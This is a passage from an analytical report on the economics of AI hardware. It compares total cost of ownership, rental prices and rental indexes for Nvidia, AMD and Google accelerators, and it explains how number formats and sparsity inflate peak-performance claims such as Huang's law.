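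The same calculation for Rubin gives $80,000 to $88,000 per GPU, or $5.8 million to $6.3 million per rack. Morgan Stanley estimates $7.8 million per rack. At that price and a 5.9% cost of capital, Rubin would cost about $4.30 an hour, which is 1.85 times the cost of GB300 instead of 1.56 times. Any gain in speed has to be divided by this factor, so the disagreement over Rubin's price carries through almost fully to its performance per TCO dollar.

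A single firm's estimates can also shift quickly. In May 2026, *AI Value Capture*, by Nishball and colleagues, put the GB300's TCO about 70% above the H100's. By July the firm's estimate of the gap was 97%, perhaps partly because of rising memory prices. The May article reports that the best GB300 setup produced about 17 times as much output per GPU as the best H100 setup in an 8-bit format, which works out to 10 times as much per TCO dollar at the May costs and 8.6 times at the July costs.

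Neoclouds pay more than hyperscalers for the same GPUs. *AI Value Capture* gives an example in which networking costs a neocloud 94% more, which raises the capital cost of the whole system by 10%. Financing makes a similar difference. *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026) reports that Meta's five-year bonds yield about 5%. The neocloud CoreWeave paid 5.9% on a loan that Meta backed, but its unsecured bonds yield about 10%. If these yields stand in for the cost of capital, and a neocloud pays 10% more for its system and borrows at 10% instead of 5%, its capital cost per hour over four years is about 23% higher than a hyperscaler's.

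Their own modelling suggests that this is about the right size for the financing part. Raising the interest rate from 5.62% to 10% cuts a neocloud's pre-tax profit margin from 14.8% to 5.4%, which means its costs rise by 11%. The same change in the cost of capital also raises the five-year cost in the worked example, including electricity, by 11%.

### Google's TPUs on a TCO basis

Google's TPUs have a smaller price-performance lead over Nvidia's GPUs when measured by total cost of ownership (TCO) than by chip price, because both need buildings, power and networks. The TPU v7 is about 90% as fast as the GB200 on Epoch AI's performance measure, and SemiAnalysis estimates that its hourly TCO is 45% lower, so it delivers about 1.6 times as much performance per dollar of TCO. It delivers 2.8 times as much per dollar of chip price using Epoch AI's figures, which compare Google's procurement cost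 with Nvidia's selling price.

Google may do better than 1.6 at its own costs, because SemiAnalysis's figure of $1.03 per hour seems to estimate the cost to an outside buyer. On the same assumptions as for the GB300, that figure implies a purchase cost of $23,000 to $25,000 per TPU, which is close to the $25,000 per chip that Anthropic is paying for finished racks.

### When a cheaper chip wins

A cheaper chip wins on TCO if it loses less in speed than it saves in total cost. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *An Inquiry into Datacenter TCO for LLM Inference with FP8*, express this as a ratio for two systems that must handle the same amount of traffic. If servers make up a share s of the expensive system's TCO, and both systems need the same infrastructure per server, their formula simplifies to:

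TCO of the cheaper system ÷ TCO of the expensive one = (s × price ratio + 1 − s) ÷ speed ratio

A slower system needs more servers, and each of them needs space, power and cooling. A discount on the server does nothing to reduce those costs. Kim and colleagues set s at 50% for simplicity. For expensive Nvidia hardware, the SemiAnalysis figures suggest something closer to 80%, which makes cheap rivals more competitive:

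| Price of the cheaper server, relative to the other | Speed needed to break even, s = 50% | Speed needed to break even, s = 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 84% |
| 50% | 75% | 60% |
| 20% | 60% | 36% |
| Free | 50% | 20% |

Kim and colleagues quote Jensen Huang's claim that Nvidia would beat a competitor on TCO even if the competitor's chips were free. The bottom row shows that even a free server costs more for the same work if it runs at less than 20% to 50% of the Nvidia system's speed. If only the chips were free and the buyer still had to pay for the rest of the server, that break-even speed would be higher.

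The speed ratio between two chips depends on the task. Kim and colleagues compared Intel's Gaudi 2 with the H100, whose peak speed in 8-bit formats is 2.3 times as high. When the chips multiplied large matrices, the Gaudi 2 reached 70% of the H100's speed. When they processed a prompt, the H100 was up to twice as fast. Generating an answer involves long, thin matrices, and on a typical one the Gaudi 2 was nearly twice as fast, at 253 TFLOP/s against 134.

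With s at 80%, a Gaudi server with half the H100's speed would have to cost less than 38% as much as an H100 server to process prompts more cheaply. If it generated answers as fast as the matrix test suggests, it would do so more cheaply even at the same server price. The Gaudi also drew 460 to 490 watts on the larger matrices, compared with 690 for the H100. Lower power lets an owner fit more servers into each rack and reduces the infrastructure cost per server, which the simplified formula leaves out.

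In newer benchmarks, cheaper chips have much worse price-performance on some workloads and better price-performance on others. AMD's MI355X costs 81% as much per hour as the GB200, so it needs at least 81% of the GB200's speed to match its price-performance. On the language model GLM 5, at 36 tokens (word fragments) per second per user, the GB200 delivers seven times as much output per TCO dollar. In SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar*, the GB200's advantage is more than fivefold at 59 tokens per second per user but only 6% at 98. At the higher rate, the MI355X has about 76% of the GB200's speed, slightly less than the 81% it needs. SemiAnalysis warns that some of its configurations count only part of the chips involved, so these ratios are approximate.

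Chen and colleagues found cases in which AMD's chips beat Nvidia's. On OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B, the MI300X cost less than the H100 for the same work at every response speed they tested. The MI355X beat the B200 on a summarising task as long as each user received fewer than 225 tokens per second.

A cheaper chip can also cost less per token when the task doesn't use what makes the other chip more expensive. The main difference between the GB200 and the B200 is that the GB200 has fast links among 72 GPUs and the B200 among eight. Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026) measured both on a DeepSeek model in *InferenceX v2*. At 60 tokens per second per user, each GPU in the GB200 rack produced nearly three times as many tokens as a B200. At 130, the GB200 had almost no advantage because the work fitted within eight GPUs, and the B200 was cheaper per token.

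Software can change an accelerator's cost per token even when its hourly cost stays the same. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference costs* still uses the July 2026 TCO estimates, but the B200's cost on a newer GLM model fell by 53% within two months of 2 October, to 2.9 cents per million tokens, nearly matching the MI355X's 2.8 cents.

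## Using rental prices, and choosing among the three costs

A rental price is what a cloud customer pays for one accelerator for one hour. In the long run it has to cover the owner's TCO, including the cost of hours when nobody rents the chip. The rest is profit, which depends on supply and demand.

*Who Pays for Thinking?* (2026), a paper on billing for the hidden reasoning of language models, contains a cost scenario for an eight-GPU server priced at $285,000. Before electricity, each GPU has to bring in $3.40 per busy hour at 50% use, $2.40 at 70% and $1.90 at 90%. Electricity, at the paper's price of $0.15 per kWh, adds at most about $0.20.

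In mid-October 2026, an index of neocloud transactions put the H100 at $2.74 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The server in the scenario has roughly the price and power draw of an H100 system. At that rent, its owner would lose about $0.85 per busy hour at 50% use, but would earn about $0.15 at 70% and $0.65 at 90%.

Researchers like rental prices because they can look them up. A rental price already includes electricity, cooling, staff and the building, and the analyst doesn't have to assume a service life or a cost of capital. Some rental price indexes update every hour. Rental prices also exist for chips that their maker doesn't sell to others, as was long the case for Google's TPUs.

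The rental price of a chip also measures what it costs the owner to leave it idle. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) values each GPU-hour lost to construction delays at $2.40, the spot rental price of an H100, because a cloud company with no better use for a chip can rent it out. The paper treats this value as a probable lower bound for AI labs that use their chips only for research and training.

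### On-demand, reserved and spot prices

On-demand customers pay a posted price and can stop at any time. Customers who reserve capacity commit to a term, which can run from a month to five years, and often have to prepay. Spot customers rent the provider's spare capacity, usually at a discount, but the provider can take it back at short notice.

Most rental spending is on reserved contracts, whose prices are private. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that most of the rental market consists of contracts of six months or longer, negotiated between two parties. On-demand providers tend to change their posted prices only when nearly all their chips are busy or too many are idle, so prices stay flat for long periods and then change abruptly. In a shortage, the usual discounts can disappear. In early 2026, for example, customers were competing to pay Amazon $14 an hour for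 B200 spot capacity.

The same chip can therefore have very different rental prices in the same month. *AquiLLM* (2026), a paper on a research assistant that runs on open models, lists on-demand H100 prices from September 2026 of about $2 to $3.50 an hour at specialist clouds and $7 to $11 at hyperscalers. EconoTimes reported a median advertised price of $3.53 in October, 29% above the transaction index. A study that used advertised prices for one year and transaction prices for the next would show a large gain in price-performance even if neither price had changed.

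Providers also differ in what their hourly price includes. *Agora* (2025), a proposal for charging by the resources a job consumes, surveys ten providers and finds that several bill separately for the GPU, CPU and memory. The GPU price alone from these providers is not comparable with a price that covers all three.

### How rental indexes work

An index maker has to decide which prices to count, how to weight them and how to handle suspicious prices. CF Benchmarks' *CF H100 Neo-Cloud GPU Compute Index* (2026), a draft method, sets rules for all three. Every hour, the index collects on-demand H100 quotes from 15 clouds and marketplaces, excluding hyperscalers. Each quote has equal weight, but no provider can have more than 25% of the total weight.

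Suppose a marketplace supplies 60 of 100 quotes, all at $2.00, and the other providers charge $3.00. A plain average gives $2.40, while the capped index gives $2.75. Both are calculated from quotes, so neither reflects how many hours customers rented at each price.

The rules for suspicious prices can also delay the index's response to a real change. CF Benchmarks drops a provider whose average price moves by more than 33% from its last accepted value, and readmits it once its price is within 30% of the median of the others. If one provider raised its price from $2.00 to $3.00 in a sudden shortage, the index would exclude that provider until the median of the others reached about $2.31.

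Other indexes count different things:

- SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes hourly indexes for the A100, H100 and B200 that include hyperscalers and give them more weight than neoclouds and marketplaces. The H100 index also blends in a survey of contract prices.
- SemiAnalysis publishes a separate monthly index for one-year H100 contracts, based on a survey of more than 100 market participants.
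- Ornn uses only completed spot transactions, as Chowdhry (2026), in *Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn Launching Suite Of GPU Compute Futures Contracts*, reports.
- Silicon Data (2025) launched its H100 index with 3.5 million price points from rental platforms, adjusted to a standard configuration. Finance Magnates' *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5* describes its H100 and B200 indexes as tracking on-demand prices.

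The choice matters most when the market is tight. From December 2025 to March 2026, SemiAnalysis's composite H100 index stayed at about $2.80. Over the same months, on-demand capacity sold out and the midpoint of the one-year contract range rose by 36%, from about $1.73 to $2.35. A researcher who relied on the composite would have missed the shortage.

Some indexes come with a unit for comparing chips. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) describes the Standardized Compute Unit used with Silicon Data's indexes, which equals one H100 running in FP16 for one hour. Preset coefficients convert time on other chips into H100-hours. A price per unit is therefore a price-performance figure, and its accuracy depends on those coefficients.

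Outsiders can check little of this. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which is considering whether to allow futures on these indexes, has asked what share of rentals have undisclosed prices. According to the law firm Baker Botts, the commission has also asked whether a contract should depend on a price it cannot verify.

### Rents can hide progress between generations

Suppose an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour and takes 100 hours to finish a job, so the job costs $250. A new chip is 2.5 times as fast and finishes in 40 hours. If the new chip rents for $4.00 an hour, the job costs $160, and every customer who can switch will. The extra demand raises the new chip's rental price, while H100 owners cut their prices to keep customers. Once the new chip rents for $5.50 and the H100 for $2.20, the job costs $220 on either, and nobody has a reason to switch.

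An analyst who compared the two chips on that date would find that they do the same amount of work per rental dollar. But if the new chip costs its owner 1.6 times as much per hour as the H100 (roughly SemiAnalysis's estimate for the GB200), it does about 1.6 times as much work per dollar of TCO. The new chip's owner keeps the difference as profit.

Actual rents move only part of the way towards equality. The investor Tunguz, using Ornn's index, reports that the B200's rent rose from $2.31 in early March 2026 to $4.95 about six weeks later, while its premium over the older H200 widened from $0.28 to $1.80. The H200's rent therefore rose from about $2.03 to $3.15. The B200's peak speed is about 2.3 times the H200's, so its advantage in peak speed per rental dollar shrank from 2.0 times to 1.5 times, although neither chip changed.

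The gap persists partly because some customers can't switch hardware without losing efficiency. SemiAnalysis notes that some large language models run best on GB300 racks, while some training jobs still get their best price-performance from H100s.

### Rents over time mix progress with shortage

In the example above, the cost of the job fell from $250 to $220 after the new chip arrived, so comparing dates captures some of the progress. But it also captures the effects of shortages and gluts. The B200's rental price rose from $2.31 to $4.95, which cut the work that a rental dollar bought on that chip by 53%. At Epoch AI's growth rate of 49% a year, hardware progress would take nearly two years to make up the loss.

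A shortage can even make progress look negative. Suppose an H100 rents for $2.00 an hour during a glut, and a year later a chip 2.5 times as fast rents for $6.00 an hour during a shortage. Because the rent has tripled, work per rental dollar has fallen by 17%.

Adjusting for the change in the H100's own rent removes the effect of the shortage but brings back the problem that rents adjust to what each chip can do. If the H100's rent rose from $2.00 to $3.00, the market as a whole became 50% more expensive, and dividing the later rent by 1.5 turns the 17% fall into a 25% gain. This is the same as comparing the two chips on the later date, when one offers 2.5 times the speed of the other for twice the rent. Rents alone cannot separate progress from scarcity, so the analyst also needs an estimate of what the chips cost to buy or own.

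### The same training runs costed both ways

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* estimated the cost of training leading models up to 2023 by both ownership and rental. The ownership estimate added the value the chips lost during training to the cost of electricity. The rental estimate multiplied chip-hours by a cloud price. This was normally the price for a three-year commitment, because quotes from cloud companies suggested it was closest to what developers paid.

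On average, the rental estimates were about twice as high as the ownership estimates. The study's explanation is that most developers own their hardware or have private deals with a cloud company. But some of the gap probably reflects the costs of financing, buildings and data-centre staff, which the ownership method left out.

Two models with independently reported costs gave the study a check, with mixed results:

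| Model | Reported or inferred cost | Ownership estimate | Rental estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-176B | $1.2 million | $0.8–0.9 million | $2.0 million |
| OPT-175B | $2.0 million | $0.7 million | $1.5 million |

The two methods agreed much better on growth. Costs rose by a factor of 2.4 a year under the ownership method and 2.5 under the rental method, a difference that was not statistically significant. But this agreement depends on rough estimates of what TPUs cost Google. Without the models trained on TPUs, the ownership figure was about 2.9.

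In newer figures, the gap between rental price and cost appears to depend on who owns the chips. SemiAnalysis put a hyperscaler's TCO for an H100 at $1.17 an hour in July 2026, and October's transaction price of $2.74 was 2.3 times that. If the hyperscaler's chips were busy only 70% of the time, the ratio would fall to 1.6. The owner in *Who Pays for Thinking?* has costs of about $2.60 per busy hour, including electricity, which is close to the rental price.

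Ownership estimates also depend on market conditions, which affect resale values. The study assumed that chips lose about 28% of their value each year, so a three-year-old server would be worth 38% of its original price. In 2026, Hashrate Index's *Announcement* gave a median asking price of $246,000 for refurbished eight-GPU H100 servers, or 91% of SemiAnalysis's 2023 estimate for a new one. Servers may sell for less than the asking price, but an owner who could sell near that price has lost far less than the study assumed.

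### Choosing a cost

Epoch AI's 2026 trend uses purchase prices, which are a sensible choice for a study of hardware but would be a poor guide to what a cloud customer pays.

Anyone forecasting training budgets has to distinguish the cost of a run from the money needed to start it. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* put the hardware used to train GPT-4 at $800 million, but the cost of the final training run at only $40 million, including electricity. The rest of the hardware's value remained available for other work.

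| Who is asking | Question | Cost to use | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Which hardware should we install? | TCO per productive hour, based on actual quotes | Use the same service life and share of productive hours for each option unless there is evidence that they differ |
| Renter | Which chip will do our job most cheaply? | Rental price quoted for the term needed | Measure speed on the job itself |
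| Forecaster of technology | How fast is hardware improving? | Purchase price, adjusted for inflation | Cover the same equipment every year, and use production cost to check for changes in margins |
| Forecaster of training budgets | What will a training run cost? | TCO if the developer owns its chips, contract rent if it doesn't | Use the full purchase cost to estimate how much money the developer must raise |
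| Statistician | How have prices changed? | Transaction prices: purchase prices for investment in hardware, rents for cloud services | Compare the same chip on the same contract terms |

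## Comparing peak figures across number formats and sparsity

Most studies take the performance half of the ratio from a chip's specification sheet, which lists several peak speeds for the same chip. Slides published by the computing society ACM give eight for the tensor cores of Nvidia's A100, in trillions of operations per second:

| Format | Dense | Sparse |
|---|---|---|
| TF32 (a shortened FP32) | 156 | 312 |
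| FP16 or BF16 (both 16 bits) | 312 | 624 |
| INT8 (8-bit integers) | 624 | 1,248 |
| INT4 (4-bit integers) | 1,248 | 2,496 |

The highest of the eight peak figures is 16 times the lowest, and all eight are correct. The sparse figures apply only if half the values in one of the two matrices being multiplied are zeros in a fixed pattern. A peak figure is of little use unless the reader knows its number format and whether it is dense or sparse. Qualcomm (2025) says its own figures are usually dense, because those represent the processor's "true hardware performance". Nvidia's headline figures have often been sparse.

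### Where a peak figure comes from

A peak is the product of three numbers:

peak operations per second = processing blocks × operations per block per tick × clock speed

According to *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026), Nvidia's Rubin GPU has 224 blocks, each of which can perform 32,768 multiply-and-add steps per clock tick in FP4, and its clock runs at 2.38 GHz. Each step counts as two operations, so the peak is 224 × 32,768 × 2 × 2.38 billion, or 35 petaFLOP/s. Blackwell's GB200 has 160 blocks, each performing half as many steps per tick, and a 1.90 GHz clock, so its peak is 10 petaFLOP/s.

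A chip can perform more operations per tick on shorter numbers. Its registers and wires carry a fixed number of bits at a time, so they can supply the multipliers with twice as many 8-bit numbers as 16-bit ones. A multiplier for short numbers also takes up less silicon. In *Capability Gain from ISA to Shared Execution on AMD MI300A and MI250X*, Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran (2026) timed individual instructions on AMD's MI300A and found that an 8-bit matrix instruction performed exactly twice as many operations as a 16-bit one in the same number of ticks.

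Tensor cores also increase the operations per tick. An ordinary GPU core performs one multiply-and-add per tick, and the chip spends energy fetching and decoding each instruction. A tensor core multiplies two small blocks of numbers with one instruction, which spreads that overhead over many multiplications. *Hardware for Deep Learning*, a 2023 Hot Chips keynote by Nvidia's head of research, Bill Dally, gives peak FP16 figures of 21 TFLOP/s for the P100, which has no tensor cores, and 125 TFLOP/s for the V100, which has them.

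Designers can depart from the doubling rule. FP4 is three times as fast as FP8 on the GB300, and FP8 is 4.4 times as fast as FP16 on Rubin. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference* lists Rubin's peak for 8-bit integers (INT8) at only 250 trillion operations per second, which is one-seventieth of its FP8 peak and less than half the INT8 peak of the A100, a chip from 2020.

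### How 2:4 sparsity doubles the stated peak

Multiplying by zero adds nothing to a sum, so a chip can skip the zeros if it can locate them. Since the A100, Nvidia's chips have supported 2:4 structured sparsity, in which at least two of every four neighbouring values in one matrix are zero. The chip stores the other two values, each with a 2-bit index that records its position, and uses the indices to pick out the matching values from the other matrix. This halves the number of multiplications, so Nvidia doubles the stated peak.

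Trained models rarely have zeros in this pattern, so developers have to create them by pruning. Suppose four neighbouring weights are 0.9, −0.1, 0.05 and −0.7, and the inputs they multiply are 2, 5, 1 and 3. The exact sum is −0.75. Pruning keeps the two weights with the largest magnitude, 0.9 and −0.7, and sets the others to zero, which changes the sum to −0.3. A model can tolerate some errors of this kind, but pruning introduces them throughout the network.

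*Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?* (Qin, 2026) describes further limits. Only one of the two matrices can be sparse, and only the multiplication gets faster, so time spent compressing data reduces the gain. Sparsity also saves less than half the memory. With 8-bit values, each group of four is stored as two values and two 2-bit indices, which takes 20 bits, the same as four unpruned 5-bit values.

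Qin tested two 8-billion-parameter language models on three generations of Nvidia GPUs to compare adding sparsity with switching to a shorter number format. Switching was faster and more accurate as long as the GPU supported a shorter format. Sparse FP16 and dense FP8 have the same theoretical peak, but FP16 with sparse weights ran at 74% to 89% of dense FP8's speed, and its errors were five to sixteen times as large.

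Sparsity helped more once a model was already in the shortest format available. Added to FP8, it made the main matrix multiplications 1.3 to 1.7 times as fast. In a complete serving system on an H100, the gain was 27% when processing prompts and 16% to 18% when generating text. The accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics problems depended heavily on retraining:

| Version of the model | FP8 | FP4 on Blackwell |
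|---|---|---|
| Dense | 55% | 46% |
| Pruned, no retraining | 3% | 2% |
| Pruned, then retrained on 1 billion tokens | 31% | 13% |
| Pruned, then retrained on 13 billion tokens | 63% | – |

With only 250 problems, the gap between 55% and 63% may well be due to chance. The FP4 results are worse partly because Blackwell requires a stricter pattern in that format, with zeros in adjacent pairs. Retraining on a billion tokens restored most of the FP8 model's ability to predict text but only about half of its mathematics score, so testing text prediction alone would overstate the sparse model's recovery.

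Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran found smaller speed gains from sparsity on AMD hardware. The MI300A's sparse peak is twice its dense peak, but with AMD's software library, sparse multiplication was at most 1.1 times as fast as dense. The speedup rose to 1.39 times when eight jobs shared the chip.

Few developers use 2:4 sparsity. According to Qin, vLLM and LLM Compressor, two popular open-source tools for running compressed models, removed support for it in 2026 because of low use. A milder pattern, which keeps six of every eight weights, might have better prospects. *SlideSparse* presents a way to run such models on 2:4 hardware, with a measured speed-up of 1.33 times, close to the theoretical limit of 4/3. For a general comparison between chips, though, the dense peak is much closer to what most models can use.

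### Rubin against Blackwell

NVIDIA lists these peaks for one Rubin GPU (NVFP4 is its version of FP4):

| Nvidia's label | PetaFLOP/s | Type, from the footnotes |
|---|---|---|
| NVFP4 Inference | 50 | Sparse |
| NVFP4 Training | 35 | Dense |
| FP8/FP6 Training | 17.5 | Dense |
| FP16/BF16 | 4 | Dense |

For a model that can't use sparsity, Rubin's peak is 35 petaFLOP/s for both training and inference, although the labels make inference look faster. The 3,600 petaFLOP/s often quoted for a Rubin rack is also a sparse figure, and the dense figure is 2,520 petaFLOP/s.

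SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026) reported that Rubin had five times Blackwell's inference performance, based on 50 petaFLOP/s against 10. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* gave the same ratio. Nvidia makes this comparison itself in NVIDIA's *3 Ways NVFP4 Accelerates AI Training and Inference*. But Blackwell's 10 is a dense figure, and its sparse peak is 20. Depending on the figures used, Rubin's advantage is anywhere from 1.6 to 5 times:

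| Rubin's peak divided by Blackwell's | GB200 | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse FP4 over dense FP4 | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| Sparse FP4 over sparse FP4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Dense FP4 over dense FP4 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Dense FP8 over dense FP8 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Dense FP16 over dense FP16 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Lockwood records the Rubin rack as having 3.3 times the performance of a GB300 rack. The top row also shows that this figure is the ratio of a sparse peak to a dense one.

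Halving the sparse peak no longer gives the dense peak. Nvidia raised the GB300's dense FP4 peak to 15 petaFLOP/s but left its sparse peak at 20, only 1.33 times as high. Rubin's sparse peak is 50 petaFLOP/s, 1.43 times its dense peak of 35, so halving it would give 25 instead.

The gain is much smaller in FP16 because Nvidia doubled the width of its tensor cores only for FP4 and FP8, as Chu and colleagues explain. The additional blocks and faster clock would make Rubin 1.75 times as fast as the GB200 in FP16, but Nvidia's listed peak is slightly lower.

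Whether Rubin is better value than the GB200 can depend on the number format. SemiAnalysis estimated in July that Rubin's hourly TCO is 1.94 times the GB200's. On that estimate, Rubin's peak performance per TCO dollar is 2.6 times the GB200's on the headline figures and 1.8 times in dense FP4 or FP8, but 18% lower in FP16.

### Rubin's adaptive sparsity

Nvidia argues that Rubin's sparse peak is easier to use than earlier ones because the chip creates the sparsity itself while the model runs. According to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), the company claims that most models need no changes or retraining, and that operators can turn the feature on with a software flag.

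Nvidia gives an example from attention, the part of a language model that determines which earlier tokens matter for the current one. The chip calculates a score for every earlier token. As it loads the scores for the next step, it compresses them into the 2:4 pattern. It then turns the remaining scores into weights and uses its sparse hardware to combine the corresponding values. Nvidia says this makes the steps after compression about twice as fast.

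Sparsity is promising in attention because attention weights depend exponentially on the scores. A token whose score is 5 below the highest gets less than 1% of the top token's weight, so dropping it has little effect. In Qin's tests, keeping the two largest of every four attention scores came closer to the accuracy of short number formats than most other uses of 2:4 sparsity did. It often improved retrieval from long documents but never significantly improved mathematics. But on existing GPUs, compressing the scores took so long that the sparse version ran at about half the speed of the dense one. Rubin's compression hardware is meant to remove that delay.

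In February, Chu and colleagues described the feature as removing only true zeros, which would leave accuracy unchanged. Nvidia's later account implies that the chip also drops small non-zero values. Even if all four scores in a group are large, the 2:4 pattern still drops two. The sparse result is therefore an approximation, and how good it is depends on the model.

The case is weaker outside attention. Nvidia says the feature also applies to the feed-forward layers, where small values don't become exponentially less important. When Qin pruned the inputs to the linear layers of Qwen3-8B without retraining, the model's mathematics score was 26 percentage points lower than with a 4-bit format of the same nominal speed. Rubin's method may be more selective, and Nvidia's slides show sparse results close to dense ones on several benchmarks. But Nvidia ran these tests itself, and Chu and colleagues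 report that many engineers doubted the feature would work well. The 35 petaFLOP/s figure is safer for comparisons.

### Taking Huang's law apart

Huang's law is the claim that Nvidia's AI chips become about 1,000 times faster in a decade or less. Nvidia's *Heeding Huang's Law* says the magazine IEEE Spectrum named the law after Jensen Huang. IoT World Today's *Nvidia CEO Next Wave of AI Highlights Advances in Robotics* reported that in 2024 Huang put the gain at 1,000 times in eight years, from 19 TFLOP/s in 2016 to 20,000 TFLOP/s on Blackwell.

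The first figure is the P100's peak in FP16, while the second is Blackwell's sparse peak in FP4. The Next Platform's *Nvidia Unfolds GPU, Interconnect Roadmaps Out To 2027* (2024) divided the ratio by four to remove the effect of the shorter format. Sparsity accounts for a further factor of two:

| What the comparison includes | Gain from 2016 to 2024 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter format and sparsity | 1,053× | 0.8 years |
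| Sparsity only | 263× | 1.0 years |
| Neither | 132× | 1.1 years |

The bottom row equals the GB200's dense FP16 peak of 2,500 TFLOP/s divided by the P100's 19 TFLOP/s. Progress was still very fast, but part of it came from the one-time introduction of tensor cores. If we start from the V100 in 2017 instead, the dense FP16 peak rose 20-fold by 2024, a doubling time of 1.6 years. By 2026, with Rubin, it had risen 32-fold, a doubling time of 1.8 years.

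Del Sozzo and colleagues found that dense FP16 performance doubled every 1.43 years. They criticise Huang's law for mixing number formats, which by their calculation makes progress look nearly twice as fast as it was.

In his 2023 keynote, Dally splits an earlier thousandfold gain into four factors: about 16 from number formats, 12.5 from more complex instructions such as those for tensor cores, 2.5 from better manufacturing and 2 from sparsity. The gain from number formats is larger than the fourfold reduction in bits, from 32 to 8, probably because a multiplier's circuitry grows roughly with the square of the number of bits. Shorter numbers therefore free up space for many more multipliers.

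Later Nvidia slides published by the National Academies extend the comparison to Blackwell and give a 5,000-fold gain over 12 years. Number formats now account for a factor of 32, and doubling the silicon area adds a new factor of 2. Without formats and sparsity, the gain is about 80-fold, or a doubling every 1.9 years. The extra silicon also raises the chip's cost, so the gain per dollar is smaller.

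Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute in 10 Years* claims a much larger gain. The increase from the P100's 19 TFLOP/s to Rubin's sparse 50 petaFLOP/s is only about 2,600-fold. The remaining factor of 15,000 must come from something other than the peak speed of one GPU, most likely a larger number of GPUs.

### Total Processing Performance

Total Processing Performance (TPP) is an attempt to put all formats on one scale. It multiplies a chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in the format. US export rules set thresholds in TPP, and the think tank IFP says the H100 and H200 exceed the current ones by almost ten times. Epoch AI uses TPP as the performance measure in its 2026 price-performance series.

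If halving the bits exactly doubles the speed, a chip has the same TPP in every format. The table multiplies dense peaks in TFLOP/s (or trillions of integer operations per second) by the number of bits:

| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 304 | – | – |
| A100 | 4,992 | 4,992 | 4,992 |
| H100 | 15,840 | 15,840 | – |
| GB200 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| GB300 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 |
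| Rubin | 64,000 | 140,000 | 140,000 |

TPP works as intended for the A100, H100 and GB200. For the GB300 and Rubin, its value depends on the format, so the highest value mostly reflects which formats Nvidia chose to favour.

Epoch AI reports that a GB300 has roughly 200 times the performance of a P100 at about 5.5 times the price, or about 37 times the performance per dollar. The factor of 200 comes from measuring the GB300 in FP4. In FP16, the GB300 is about 132 times as fast as the P100 and delivers about 24 times the performance per dollar.

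The choice of number format also affects results for recent years. In FP8 and FP16, the GB300 is no faster than the GB200 but costs about 15% more, so a buyer who doesn't use FP4 gets about 13% less performance per dollar from the GB300. GB300s made up just over half of the spending that Epoch AI tracked in the last quarter of 2025. Scoring them at 40,000 instead of 60,000 would lower that quarter's average performance per dollar by about 18%.

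TPP also weights a 4-bit operation at a quarter of a 16-bit one. If a model works equally well in both formats, this understates the value of the 4-bit operation. From the H100 to the GB200, TPP rises by a factor of 2.5, but a company that also moves from FP8 to FP4 gets a fivefold increase in peak speed. If the model needs 16 bits, TPP overstates Rubin's performance.

### Whether shorter formats count as progress

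The case for counting gains from shorter number formats is that customers pay for a working model and have no reason to care how many bits it uses. Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Hardware* notes that developers have been moving to shorter formats as new hardware supports them. Training can benefit too. In *3 Ways NVFP4 Accelerates AI Training and Inference*, NVIDIA reports that 512 GB300s using FP4 trained Llama 3.1 405B to a set quality 1.9 times as fast as 512 GB200s using FP8. The GB300's peak FP4 speed is three times the GB200's peak FP8 speed, so the gain was substantial but well below what the specification sheets suggest.

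Del Sozzo and colleagues object that shorter number formats can do less and that formats cannot keep getting shorter. Two more halvings from 4 bits would leave each number with a single bit. A forecaster who extrapolates a trend that includes the move from 16 bits to 4 therefore assumes gains that hardware designers cannot keep repeating.

Shorter formats can also reduce accuracy. In Qin's tests, the dense Llama-3.1-8B solved 60% of the mathematics problems in BF16, 55% in FP8 and 46% in FP4. Nvidia says FP4 can match the accuracy of longer formats, but this evidently depends on the model and how developers convert it.

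Software can also cancel out the speed gain. On the MI300A, Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran found that a language-model layer in FP8 ran at 86% of its FP16 speed because the software converted the numbers in a separate step.

The choice of number format can also change policy estimates. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* estimates that, without chip exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much new AI computing capacity as China in 2026. The range depends on whether Blackwell chips are counted in FP8 or FP4.

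Shorter formats are real progress for models that can use them, but the gain from them should be a separate factor in the calculation. A like-for-like comparison starts with dense peaks in the same format, for the same unit of hardware. If the model keeps its quality in a shorter format, the analyst can then multiply by the gain from that format. Sparsity should be included only if the model runs with it, using the measured speed-up.

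When a company moves from H100s in FP8 to Rubin in FP4, its dense peak rises by a factor of nearly 18. The new hardware contributes a factor of 8.8, measured in FP8, and the change of format contributes a factor of 2. If the company's models need FP16, the peak rises by a factor of about 4. For a trend that goes back to the P100, dense FP16 is the natural choice because every major Nvidia data-centre GPU since then supports it.

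## Measuring how much of the peak a training run achieves

No training run reaches a chip's peak speed. Model FLOP utilization (MFU) is the share of that peak a run achieves, counting only the arithmetic the model requires. Multiplying the peak by MFU gives the achieved speed, and dividing that by cost gives the achieved performance per dollar.

### The calculation

MFU = (6 × parameters × tokens per second) ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP/s)

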